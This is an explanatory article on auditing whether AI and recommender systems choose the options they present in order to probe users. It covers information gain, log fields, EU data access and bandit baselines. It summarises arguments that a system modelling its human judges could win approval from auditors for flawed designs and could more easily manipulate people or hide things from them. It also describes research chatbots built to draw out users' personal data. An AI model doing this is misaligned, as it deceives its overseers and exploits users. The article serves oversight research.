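# Detecting Whether an AI System Is Probing Its Users Through the Options It Presents

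## What it means for a system to probe people through the options it shows

*Probing* means choosing which options to show people partly for what their responses will reveal about them. Recommender systems, shopping assistants, design tools and some chatbots show people options and record what they do with them. A streaming service displays a row of films and records which one the viewer starts. A design assistant proposes a floor plan, and the client accepts it or asks for another. These responses determine what the person gets, but they also give the system a little more information about that person. Some options reveal a great deal and others nothing, so a system that can distinguish between them can choose options for the information they will provide.

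Auditors trying to detect probing, whether regulators, academics or the developer's own safety staff, may have access only to the options a system showed and the users' responses, not to the system's reasons. A *menu* is the one or more options that a user sees at one moment. The *presentation log* is the time-ordered record of the menus and the user's responses. *Acceptance* means that the user takes, clicks or approves an option, and *predicted acceptance* is the estimated probability that they will. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) formally models this interaction. At each step, the system presents a user with a set drawn from all its items. That set depends on the data gathered so far, and the user's rating depends on their own preferences and their history with the system.

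### Exploration and exploitation

In the multi-armed bandit problem, which statisticians have long studied, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can *exploit* by playing the machine that looks best so far, or *explore* by playing a different one to find out whether it pays better, usually at some cost in expected winnings. A floor-plan assistant faces a similar choice, where the machines are the plans it could show and the payout is the user accepting one.

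For an audit, probing means choosing options to reduce uncertainty about the user. Exploration is a broader category. A system that shows a random plan one time in ten will learn from the responses, but it doesn't choose those plans for the information they provide. A system may also show a new plan to a hundred clients to learn whether the plan is any good, rather than to learn any one client's taste. Probing can serve the pursuit of acceptance, because what a system learns about a user now can help it present options the user will accept later.

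### How much an answer teaches

To say that one menu reveals more than another, the auditor needs a unit. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and a certain outcome carries 0. For a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* of yes, the entropy is

h(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The *information gain* of a menu is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user once the response is in. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it as a way of choosing experiments. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that it equals the mutual information between the response and the thing the experimenter wants to know, meaning the amount that either one tells about the other. Because that relation runs both ways, nobody has to measure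 uncertainty about the user directly. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use the symmetry to put the whole calculation in terms of responses. For a menu *m*, a response *y* and user types *t*:

information gain(*m*) = H(*y* | *m*) − Σₜ p(*t*) H(*y* | *m*, *t*)

The first term is the entropy of the predicted response. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the system knew the user's type. A menu scores high when the system cannot predict the answer now but could predict it well if it knew the user's type, which happens when different types of user would answer differently.

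Suppose an assistant shows floor plans, one at a time, to users who are equally likely to prefer open or closed layouts. Both types of user accept the standard plan with probability 0.6. Users who prefer open layouts accept the open plan with probability 0.9 and the closed plan with probability 0.1. For users who prefer closed layouts, these two probabilities are reversed.

| Plan | Acceptance, open type | Acceptance, closed type | Expected acceptance | Entropy of predicted response | Average entropy, type known | Information gain |
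|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Closed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

For the open plan, the expected acceptance rate is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.5, so the user's answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the user's type is known, the answer is split 90 to 10, and its entropy falls to h(0.9), or 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much the answer is expected to reveal about the type. Calculating from the uncertainty about the type gives the same result. An acceptance raises the probability that the user prefers open layouts from 0.5 to 0.9, and a refusal lowers it to 0.1, so either answer reduces that uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47. The standard plan has a higher expected acceptance rate, 0.6, but the answer reveals nothing about the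 user's type because both types are equally likely to accept it.

The answer to the standard plan is nearly as hard to guess as the answer to the open plan (0.97 bits against 1), but it provides no useful evidence about the user. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between unpredictability and information with Twenty Questions, where a player tries to identify a famous person. Asking whether the person is European splits the candidates about evenly and gets clear answers, for a gain of 0.80 bits in the paper's made-up figures. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gets an answer that is almost as uncertain beforehand, but it would stay uncertain even if the player knew who the person was, so the gain is only 0.01 bits. An auditor who counted answers as signs of probing because they were about as unpredictable as a coin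 flip would wrongly flag questions like the one about metal.

Information gain also depends on what the system already believes about the user. If the user has accepted the open plan once, a second plan with the same acceptance rates yields only 0.21 bits, because the system is already fairly sure what kind of user it is dealing with. Rainforth and colleagues describe adaptive experimental design as updating the beliefs after each response, recomputing the expected gain, and using it to choose the next question.

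### Why anyone would check

In most settings nobody would object to a floor-plan assistant that works out its client's taste. It is a concern in AI safety, though, because some researchers want powerful systems that know a technical domain well and know as little as possible about people. One proposal would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for inspecting its internals to confirm that it is not reasoning about anything else. The system would still have to show its designs to people, and if they accepted some and rejected others, their answers would give it information about people. A system that chose its designs to get that information would be building the model of people that its developers meant to leave out.

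In *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in early 2019, Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for caution about human models. Their term includes learned approximations of how people evaluate outcomes, such as an accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval. A log of accepted and rejected menus is good training data for such a model.

Their first worry is about audits. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network, and the people who test it in a sandbox like the result. If the system has information about transit but little about people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also has information about what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the judges, who have only their own judgement to check it with. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.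 They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. When auditors reject a flawed design and the developers debug the system, the process drifts towards designs that get past the auditors, though they think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges.

Kumar and Garrabrant's second worry is that mistakes in building a system do more damage when the system knows about people. Accidentally reversing the sign of an objective is worse if the objective concerns human preferences than if it concerns puzzles. A good psychological model makes it easier for a system to manipulate people or hide things from them. If a system accurately represents human values and cares about them, third parties can threaten those values to influence it. Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two more speculative risks. A detailed enough simulation of a person might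 itself be able to suffer, and modelling goal-directed beings might produce goal-directed subsystems, though they think human models increase this second danger only slightly. They don't present any of these arguments as decisive, and they grant that it is hard to keep knowledge of people out of a system, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

The main counterargument is that human oversight itself teaches a system about people. The system learns little about them if overseers grade only results, such as whether a proof checks. It learns far more about how people think if overseers also judge how it reached those results, and many researchers rely on this closer supervision to catch a system that gets good results by bad means. A developer who tries to keep a system from learning about people may have to give up that supervision. Defenders of the restriction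 can answer that it could be enforced, because it should be easier to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people than to tell harmless reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. The disagreement depends largely on how far one trusts oversight to separate the harmless from the manipulative.

A system that gets accept-or-reject answers will learn something about the people who give them. A workable rule against building models of people would therefore have to separate information the system picked up as a by-product from information it tried to obtain, and only the second involves probing.

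### Informative, chosen for information, and used for what

Whether a menu is informative depends only on the menu and the system's prior beliefs about the user. The open plan yields 0.53 bits of information whether it was chosen by an algorithm, a coin toss, or an architect who likes open kitchens.

Whether the system chose the menu *because* it was informative depends on its selection rule, specifically on what it would have shown if the open plan had promised the same acceptance, now and later, but revealed nothing about the user. Some systems openly choose this way, and no audit is needed to establish that they probe when their published descriptions include the formula. In one such procedure, built by Choudhury and colleagues, a language model drafts a set of possible answers to what it is trying to find out, proposes candidate questions, estimates the information gain of each, asks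 the best one and then discards the possibilities that the reply rules out. Across their versions of Twenty Questions, the procedure raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions. It also improved film recommendations.

The assistant's purpose in gathering the information is a separate matter. It might use a client's taste to draw a better plan, to raise the price for people it expects to say yes, or to get a poor design approved. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) compared ordinary chatbots with chatbots that researchers had built to extract personal data. In most of their dialogues, the ordinary ones rarely asked for such data. Participants saw the strategy that drew out the most data as low risk, while blunter requests left one of them feeling "like I was being interrogated".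 In one group of the malicious chatbots, 54.1% dealt with the user's request before asking for anything, without being told to, which suggests that good service is poor evidence of a harmless purpose. These chatbots asked their questions in plain words, which a user can notice, but a floor plan chosen to sort clients by type looks like any other floor plan.

Searches of preprints and news coverage found no study that tests an AI system's presentation log for probing. The closest is *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), which labelled the first 1,000 videos in the feeds of 220 real users as exploit or explore. A video counted as exploit if it was linked to the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a creator with a recently liked video, and as explore otherwise. A little over half the videos were labelled exploit. In shuffled feeds, about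 20% were labelled exploit by chance, and after allowing for that the researchers concluded that TikTok was exploiting known interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations. Because explore includes every video without a link to earlier behaviour, it can cover a popular video shown to everybody as well as one picked to test a guess about a single viewer. The researchers leave open whether the explore videos serve to learn about users or just to keep them watching.

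Results of this kind may not last, either. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) used automated accounts to repeat earlier audits of the platform. They found that many of the results held only in the short term, and that choosing a different metric could reverse the conclusions.

Most audits of AI assistants have not tested whether the assistant probes its users. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a field audit in which 160 American users put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and with memory off. In the preliminary results, switching memory on moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This is evidence about how the assistant uses information it already has, not about whether its earlier replies were meant to elicit that information.

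Bandit theory offers a more direct approach. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) considers an observer who watches a friend play slot machines and infers from the friend's choices how good the friend believes each machine to be. In simulations, the paper's method recovers those beliefs without any payout data, provided the observer can estimate the probability of each choice and the friend has not yet settled on one machine. An auditor with a presentation log has one advantage over this observer, because the log includes users' responses. But the paper assumes that the learner's uncertainty already affects its choices, which is what an auditor looking for probing would have to establish.

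## What the log must record and who can obtain it

An auditor can follow what happened to a user from a basic presentation log, but can't see which menus the system passed over or how it chose among them. Tests for probing depend on that information, so a log kept for an audit needs to record it too.

| Field | What the log should contain | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Menu and order | Every option on the screen and its position | Calculate what a response could reveal, or separate an option's appeal from the advantage of the top position |
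| Candidate set | All the options the system could have shown at that moment | Compare the menu with its alternatives |
| Selection probability | The probability with which the system's rule picks that menu | Tell a deliberate choice from a random one, or estimate how another rule would have done |
| Predicted acceptance | The system's estimate for each candidate, saved before the response | Measure how much acceptance the system expected to give up, or find options it rated about equally |
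| History | The earlier responses and other data about the user that the system could draw on | Work out how uncertain the system was about the user, and so the information gain |
| Model version | The software and settings behind the menu | Separate a reaction to one user from an update that changed everyone's menus |
| Response | Acceptances, refusals and menus the user ignored | Test whether later menus depend on earlier answers |
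| Time | When the menu appeared and when the response reached the system | Establish that the system had an answer before it chose the next menu |

The history field records which of the user's earlier responses the system had available. It is easy to overlook because the auditor can see those responses in the log whether or not the system had them. In the floor-plan example, a second open plan yields 0.21 bits if the assistant remembers that the client accepted the first one, and the full 0.53 bits if its memory is off.

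### What else the system could have shown

Suppose the log records that the assistant showed a new client an open plan. If all three plans were available, the assistant chose this more informative plan, with an expected acceptance of 0.5, over the standard plan, with an expected acceptance of 0.6. An auditor should look into that choice.

Suppose the client's plot is too narrow for the standard plan. Only the open and closed plans remain, and they have the same expected acceptance and the same information gain. An assistant pursuing only acceptance, or only information, would have no reason to prefer either. Showing the open plan is then no evidence of probing, but a log that omits the candidate set would look the same in the two cases.

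The auditor also needs the candidates as they stood before any step that used data about the client, or else a record of why each one was dropped. Large recommenders usually cut their catalogue to a shortlist before ranking it. If that step dropped the standard plan because the system would learn nothing from the client's response to it, a log of the shortlist would make it look as if the system had no standard plan to offer. An assistant that drafts plans from scratch has no catalogue, and the nearest equivalent is the set of drafts it produced and discarded.

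### How likely the choice was

One assistant might show new clients the standard plan nine times in ten and otherwise draw at random from all three plans, so that one new client in 30 sees the open plan because of the random draw. Another might show the open plan to every client it cannot yet classify. A log row showing the open plan looks the same under both rules unless it also records the selection probability, which is 1/30 for the first assistant and 1 for the second. Without that field, the auditor would have to estimate the probability from repeated cases, which soon run out because hardly any two clients have the same history after a few rounds.

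Selection probabilities also let an auditor estimate from the existing log how a different rule would have performed. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, describe a common method, inverse probability weighting:

estimated acceptance = (1/*n*) Σ *r* × (probability under the other rule ÷ probability under the actual rule)

Here *n* is the number of rows, and *r* is 1 if the user accepted and 0 otherwise. Suppose the actual rule shows the standard plan to a quarter of new clients, and the auditor wants to know what would happen if everyone got it. Among 1,000 clients, 250 see the standard plan and about 150 accept it. Each of those acceptances counts four times and acceptances of other plans count zero, which gives 600 in 1,000, the correct rate of 0.6. Saito and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased when the probabilities are known but can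 vary widely when the two rules differ a lot. If the actual rule never shows the standard plan, the log has no responses to reweight.

An assistant could show the open plan with probability 1 because it wanted the information or because it wrongly believed the plan was its most popular design. Predicted acceptance helps to separate these cases, but the figure comes from the system under audit and needs checking. Across many menus with a predicted acceptance of 0.6, about 60% of users should accept. If far fewer do, the figure may include something besides acceptance.

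### Auditors inside and outside the company

An auditor who works for the developer can obtain every field the developer kept, and can rebuild some that it did not. Saito and colleagues calculated their selection probabilities by simulation from the parameters the recommender used at the time, so a developer who archives each version of the selection rule and its parameters need not store every probability. However, an internal auditor lacks independence, since the developer controls both the log and what anyone else hears about it.

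A regulator or an approved academic works from whatever data the company exports. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users. The EU had designated some 25 such services, according to a September keynote by Katrin Weller reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). ChatGPT had recently joined them, classed as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI platforms.

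Researchers can apply by two routes. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers public data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives a library of public posts as an example, but such a library does not show which posts the platform presented to which user. For a presentation log, researchers must apply through a national regulator under Article 40(4), which covers non-public data. This route did not fully open until 29 October 2025, when the delegated act, the European Commission's detailed rules for it, came into force. According to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025), researchers can now request data on how a platform's systems operate, including its recommendations and algorithms. The Commission has also opened an application portal, and its rules specify what platforms must publish to help applicants, who otherwise could not know which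 fields to request.

To get data under Article 40, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, meet data-protection requirements and need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). Someone auditing for probing would have to argue that probing is such a risk. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, explains that the regulator assesses the application and, if satisfied, sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for amendments, and the dispute may go to mediation. After granting access, the regulator monitors the researchers and can withdraw access. Most requests go to the Irish regulator because most of the designated companies have their EU base in Ireland. When Matheson wrote the guide, after the Irish regulator issued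 guidance in February 2026, that regulator had not yet sent a reasoned request and had reportedly rejected one application.

The best-known enforcement has concerned public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. It also describes a Berlin court's order of 17 February 2026 that X open its public data to the organisation Democracy Reporting International for research on the Hungarian elections. The ruling strengthens researchers' right to sue, but an identical order would not give an auditor the menus an AI system showed its users.

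Even a cooperative platform may export an incomplete log. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites analyses in which the platforms' research interfaces left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Gaps that large are especially harmful when looking for probing, because a missing menu may be the one where the user's choice changed what the system presented next. Candidate sets and selection probabilities will probably be the hardest fields to get, since they describe how a commercial ranking works.

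Anyone who cannot obtain the log depends on what users can see or obtain. Users can request their own data under EU privacy law and donate it, as some TikTok users have done, but Stravato Emes notes that TikTok's exports often consist of bare links with timestamps, which lose their meaning when the links expire. An outsider can also run planted users, which are accounts with preferences fixed in advance, to get a full record of menus and responses. Neither method reveals the candidate set, the selection probabilities or the predictions.

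### Experiments that outsiders found in website code

Outsiders occasionally see more than this. Many websites run A/B tests, in which they show different visitors different versions of a page and compare the results. Websites that used the testing company Optimizely sent every visitor's browser a script defining their experiments. For *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman used a Princeton web crawler to collect these scripts from the 100,000 most popular sites in January 2016. The crawl found 3,306 sites using Optimizely and about 51,471 experiments, roughly 15 per site, with an average of 2.4 versions per experiment.

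The scripts listed the versions that a site could show and the audiences eligible for each, which is close to a candidate set. Reisman found 17 news sites that had tested headlines, and a fitness company that had labeled some visitors "IP addresses Spending more than $1000". The company had shown these visitors a button inviting them either to "learn more" about a product or to "buy now". Some entries were developers' quick repairs rather than experiments, so the total overstates the amount of testing. The crawler visited only home pages, so it missed any tests deeper in a site.

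In *Who's the Guinea Pig?* (2019), Jiang, Martin and Wilson also investigated tests on live websites, including tests with more than two versions. Their method worked only because Optimizely ran its tests in the browser, using a script sent to every visitor. Such a script can show that a company experiments on its visitors and on which groups, but it cannot contain what each visitor later clicked. Most A/B tests are also exploration rather than probing. If an AI assistant chooses its menus on the company's servers, outsiders have no such script to read.

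### Practising on logs whose rule is known

An auditor needs to know how often a test for probing raises a false alarm, wherever the log comes from. Measuring this requires a log whose selection rule is already known, and a few such logs are public.

Saito and colleagues released a log from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. For seven days in November 2019, the site randomly assigned each display of recommendations to one of two rules. One rule picked items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws a value from each range and shows the items with the highest draws. An item with little data has a wide range, so it is sometimes shown even when its average click rate is too low to justify it. In the campaign covering all 80 items, the log has about 1.4 million rows from the random rule, with a click rate of 0.35%,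 and 12.2 million from Thompson sampling, with a click rate of 0.50%. The log includes the probability of each item appearing in each position, and the researchers published the code for both rules.

An auditor might test whether a system saves its most informative items for the users it has the least data on, such as those with few past clicks. The random rule can produce this pattern only by chance. If the auditor draws 1,000 samples from the rows logged under that rule and runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on each, about 50 should trigger it. A count of 200 would mean that the test is reacting to something else, such as the mix of items on sale. The Thompson sampling rows provide a harder check. That rule's exploration is driven by uncertainty about items, not about individual shoppers, so a test that raises an alarm on those rows is detecting exploration in general.

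The ZOZOTOWN log has no user identifiers, so nobody can use it to check whether a person's menus depend on their earlier answers. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes identifiers. For about two weeks in 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's recommendations with another drawn uniformly from a pool of 7,583, without telling the users. The published log has 1,186,059 of these random exposures across 27,285 users, or about 43 each, along with the users' ordinary recommendations and 12 kinds of response. Earlier answers cannot have influenced which random video a user got, so a sound test should find no dependence on them in the random exposures.

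The ordinary recommendations are no use for this purpose because the rule that selects them is not public. Gao and colleagues also withhold how often the app inserted a random video, which they consider commercially sensitive. They dropped users with fewer than ten random exposures, so the log overrepresents heavy users, and a false-alarm rate measured on it may not hold for people who open the app once a week.

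An auditor should also check that a log described as random really is random. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) is a public collection of 32,487 headline experiments from a media company. A scholar noticed that some versions had received more or fewer views than an even split would produce, and 22% of the tests turned out to have possible problems. The archive's team reanalysed its research and found no result materially affected. A test for probing is more vulnerable to this problem because it looks for unexplained imbalances in who saw what.

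Neither the ZOZOTOWN nor the Kuaishou log contains known probing, so an auditor can use them to measure a test's false alarms but not how often it would miss probing. To measure misses, the auditor can invent a probing rule and keep only the random rows in which the option shown matches the one the rule would have picked. These rows form a log of known probing with real people's responses. With 43 exposures per user and 7,583 videos, a rule that picked one particular video would almost never match a row, so the invented rule has to choose between broad categories, such as sport and cookery.

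## What a system that wants only acceptance would show

An assistant that shows a new client the open plan instead of the standard plan lowers the chance that the client will accept. Before calling this probing, an auditor has to work out what an assistant that pursued only acceptance would have shown.

A *baseline* is a model of an assistant that wants only acceptance. Given the same candidate set and history as the assistant being audited, it assigns a probability to each menu that assistant could have shown. Every test for probing compares the log with a baseline, and the auditor's choice of baseline can largely decide the result.

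### Three hypotheses

1. *Acceptance now.* The system shows whatever the user is most likely to accept this time.
2. *Long-run acceptance.* The system pursues acceptances over many rounds. It will give up some acceptance today if what it learns wins back more later.
3. *Surplus information.* The system seeks more information about the user than later acceptances repay.

One formula covers all of them:

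score(menu) = acceptance now + *w* × acceptance later + *λ* × information gain

Here *w* is the weight on later rounds, and *λ* is the amount of acceptance the system would give up for one bit of information. Under acceptance now, both are zero. Under long-run acceptance, *w* is positive and *λ* is zero, so the system values information only for the acceptances it brings. Under surplus information, *λ* is positive.

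The floor-plan example shows how much depends on *w*. Over two rounds with a new client, an assistant that shows the standard plan twice can expect 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 acceptances. If it shows the open plan first, the client accepts with probability 0.5. After an acceptance, the probability that the client prefers open layouts rises to 0.9, so the assistant shows an open plan again, which the client accepts with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a refusal, the assistant switches to a closed plan, and by symmetry the probability of acceptance is again 0.82. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32 acceptances.

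Opening with the informative plan reduces acceptances by 0.10 in the first round and increases them by 0.22 in the second. This produces a net gain if the second round's weight is more than 0.10 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.45, of the first round's.

| Weight on the second round | Standard plan twice | Open plan, then the better-looking plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
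| 1 | 1.20 | 1.32 |

So an assistant that pursues only acceptance will probe if it gives enough weight to later rounds. An auditor who uses acceptance now as the baseline would correctly flag the open plan as probing, but that would not be evidence that the assistant has any aim besides acceptance. If the baseline is long-run acceptance with a weight of 1 on later rounds, the auditor should expect the open plan. With a weight of 0.25, the plan lowers acceptance now by 0.10 and adds only 0.055 in weighted later acceptance, so long-run acceptance no longer explains it.

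The *horizon*, the number of further rounds in which the system can use what it learns, matters in the same way. With a third round of equal weight, starting with the open plan yields about 2.16 expected acceptances, compared with 1.80 for offering the standard plan every time. An experiment can exploit the last round, because the system can no longer gain acceptances from what it learns there. However, some systems will produce the same log whether they seek long-run acceptance or surplus information.

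*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a system close to the surplus-information case. The system tries to identify the user's best option with a chosen level of confidence, in as few recommendations as possible, and it sees only whether the user accepts. In the paper's model, users reject an option only when another is clearly better, so a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. The system first repeats each option until the user rejects it, which builds up a stock of acceptances. After that it always shows the option with the fewest acceptances so far and drops any option the user rejects, until one is left. An acceptance baseline would predict few of those later menus, because it would not favor the options with the fewest acceptances. Learning from acceptances alone is also slow, because cutting the chance of a wrong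 answer tenfold takes roughly ten times as many recommendations.

### How the standard exploration rules choose

A long-run baseline should resemble a system that a company might actually run. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, note that computing the best policy is often intractable, so designers rely on simpler rules. These rules leave different traces in the logs.

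*Epsilon-greedy* shows the best-looking option most of the time, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks uniformly at random from all the options. An assistant that draws at random from its three plans one time in ten, as in the earlier example, has an epsilon of 0.1 and shows its best-looking plan with probability 0.933. That probability is the same for a new client and for one the assistant has served for years, and a random draw is no more likely to pick an informative plan than an uninformative one. This is *random exploration*, in which departures from the best-looking option are random and don't depend on uncertainty.

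A Boltzmann rule also adds noise, but gives options with higher estimated values better odds. *CoupVisor* (2026), a paper on decision support for the card game Coup, describes the rule as exploring in proportion to the spread of those estimates. In a log, options with nearly equal estimates often swap places, while an option with a much lower estimate rarely appears.

An *upper-confidence-bound* rule adds a bonus to each option's average acceptance, and the bonus shrinks as the option gathers data. In the classic version, UCB1, which Yao and colleagues adapt to describe how users explore, the score is

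score = average acceptance + √(2 ln *n* ÷ *n*ᵢ)

where *n* is the total number of trials and *n*ᵢ the number for option *i*. Suppose an assistant has shown the standard plan 80 times, with an average of 0.6, and the open plan 20 times, with an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 and 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the rule shows the open plan. This is *directed exploration*, which favours options because their outcome is uncertain. No chance is involved. The selection probability is 1, and an auditor who knows the counts and the formula can predict every menu.

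*Thompson sampling*, one of the two rules behind the ZOZOTOWN log, chooses options at random, with odds that depend on how uncertain their success rates are. It draws a rate for each option from that option's range of plausible success rates and shows the option with the highest draw. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each response then updates the range for the option shown. The rule thus chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, an idea that *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) traces to a proposal Thompson made in 1933. The floor-plan assistant would never show the standard plan under this rule, because that plan is not the best one for either type of client. Instead, it draws a type at random and shows a new client the open plan half the time and the closed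 plan the other half. It does so even when the client will never return, because the rule ignores how many rounds remain. Over two rounds, its expected number of acceptances is about 1.26, which is more than it would get by showing the standard plan twice but less than it would get from the best sequence. An auditor who expected the standard plan would flag every first menu, even though the rule contains no term for information.

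Exploration rules can also be badly tuned. Zhao and colleagues study thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise games on Roblox. A common default starts a new thumbnail with a flat distribution, in which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Against a well-tested thumbnail with a known success rate of 5%, the new one then wins about 95% of draws. This continues until the first feedback arrives, and Roblox's data arrive 3 to 7 hours late. The method they launched sets the starting distribution so that a new thumbnail wins only about 10% of draws against the established one. In a 20-day experiment, the share of impressions going to thumbnails other than the eventual best fell from 64.1% to 50.6%.

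The old rule gathered more information than later successes justified. That looks like surplus information gathering, but the cause was a poor default. An auditor who compares a log with an ideal long-run policy may therefore mistake ordinary bad engineering for probing. Timing can help distinguish the two. With batched updates, a new option's share of traffic holds steady for hours and then jumps for everyone at once, whereas menus chosen to learn about one client should change with that client's answers.

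### Greedy rules that learn anyway

A *greedy* rule always shows the option that currently seems best and never explores on purpose. The textbook objection is that if a good option does badly in its first trial, the system may never show it again and so never learn that it is good. *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking* (Han, Moparthi and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem in advertising, where a system that always shortlists the ads it currently ranks highest gets no evidence about the ads it leaves out.

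But greedy rules often learn well. Bastani and colleagues proved that with two options, a greedy rule can learn at the fastest rate any algorithm can achieve, provided that users differ enough that each option keeps looking best for some of them, whatever the rule's current estimates. They call this condition covariate diversity. It lets the rule keep gathering data on both options without deliberately exploring. The result also holds for yes-or-no responses, so it is relevant to acceptance logs.

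The proof holds only under fairly strict conditions. It covers two options and fails if the model includes an intercept, a constant term for how much an option appeals to everyone. In simulations without covariate diversity, the greedy rule succeeded in many runs but failed so badly in the others that it performed very poorly on average. On real medical data, it was among the best rules for data about brain activity and eye movements but got stuck on fetal heart recordings. On data about dosing the blood thinner warfarin, it outperformed its rivals without ever giving a patient the high dose, which was right for very few of them.

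Bastani and colleagues' theorem is about learning what options are worth from many different users, but an auditor looking for probing is more interested in what a system learns about one user from many different options. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) covers a case that fits. Each option has a list of features, and a single set of unknown weights determines how well every option does. For an assistant learning one client's tastes in floor plans, the weights are the client's tastes and the features are those of the plans. Even if an adversary picks the available options, small random changes to their features let a greedy rule with no starting data learn the weights well enough that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. When each option has its own weights, the rule needs a few observations of every option first, and the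 paper shows that it can fail without them.

If all three plans are always available, a greedy floor-plan assistant always shows the standard plan and learns nothing about the client's type. If some of the client's plots are too narrow for the standard plan, the assistant has to show an open or a closed plan, and the client's answer provides 0.53 bits of information about their type. From a few narrow plots, the assistant would learn most of what it could have learned by probing.

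Later work makes these results more precise. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, given diverse data, a greedy rule almost matches the best rate of any algorithm on the same problem. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give an exact condition for success when the set of possible explanations is finite. The greedy rule fails if the problem has a *decoy*, an alternative explanation that is correct about one inferior option but makes that option look best. For example, suppose some clients accept the standard plan with probability 0.6 and dislike the other two. An assistant that shows only the standard plan to a client who loves open layouts will see 60% acceptance, the same as it would see from one of those clients. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy rules fail in most problems without varying contexts,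 and can either succeed or fail in problems with them.

Greedy rules do better in practice than the worst cases suggest. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, ran exploration algorithms on many datasets. According to Bastani and colleagues, the greedy rule beat a wide range of these algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets, though it failed to explore efficiently on some of the rest.

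An auditor therefore can't infer probing just because a log reveals a great deal about its users. The auditor also needs to estimate how much a greedy rule would have learned from the same users and candidate sets. One tool an auditor could adapt is Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm, which starts out greedy, keeps checking whether the data on each option are varied enough for its estimates to converge, and explores only if they are not. In 1,000 simulated runs with covariate diversity and a correct starting model, it never switched to exploring, and without covariate diversity it switched in only 69. If an auditor simulates a greedy rule and finds the resulting data varied enough by this measure, the system had little need to explore, and menus that look like exploration need some other explanation.

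### Exploration and diversity in deployed recommenders

Large platforms explore on purpose and publish papers about it. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023), an early account of exploration aimed at individual users, describes a system at Facebook Watch, a video service. The system ran Thompson sampling separately for each user, over video creators that the user had never engaged with. A later stage inserted the chosen videos until they made up about 6% of what the user saw. The stated goal was to reduce uncertainty about the user's interests, so this was probing by the definition used here.

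The exploration also roughly made up for the engagement it lost. When the company showed exploratory videos but did not train its ranking model on the responses, engagement fell by 0.53%. When it did train the model on them, video consumption did not change significantly, and the number of strong connections between users and creators rose by 3.50%. A system that maximizes long-run acceptance would show this pattern. However, the responses improved a model that served everyone, so showing exploratory videos to one user also improved recommendations for others. A baseline that counts only later acceptances by the same user would understate the benefit of exploration.

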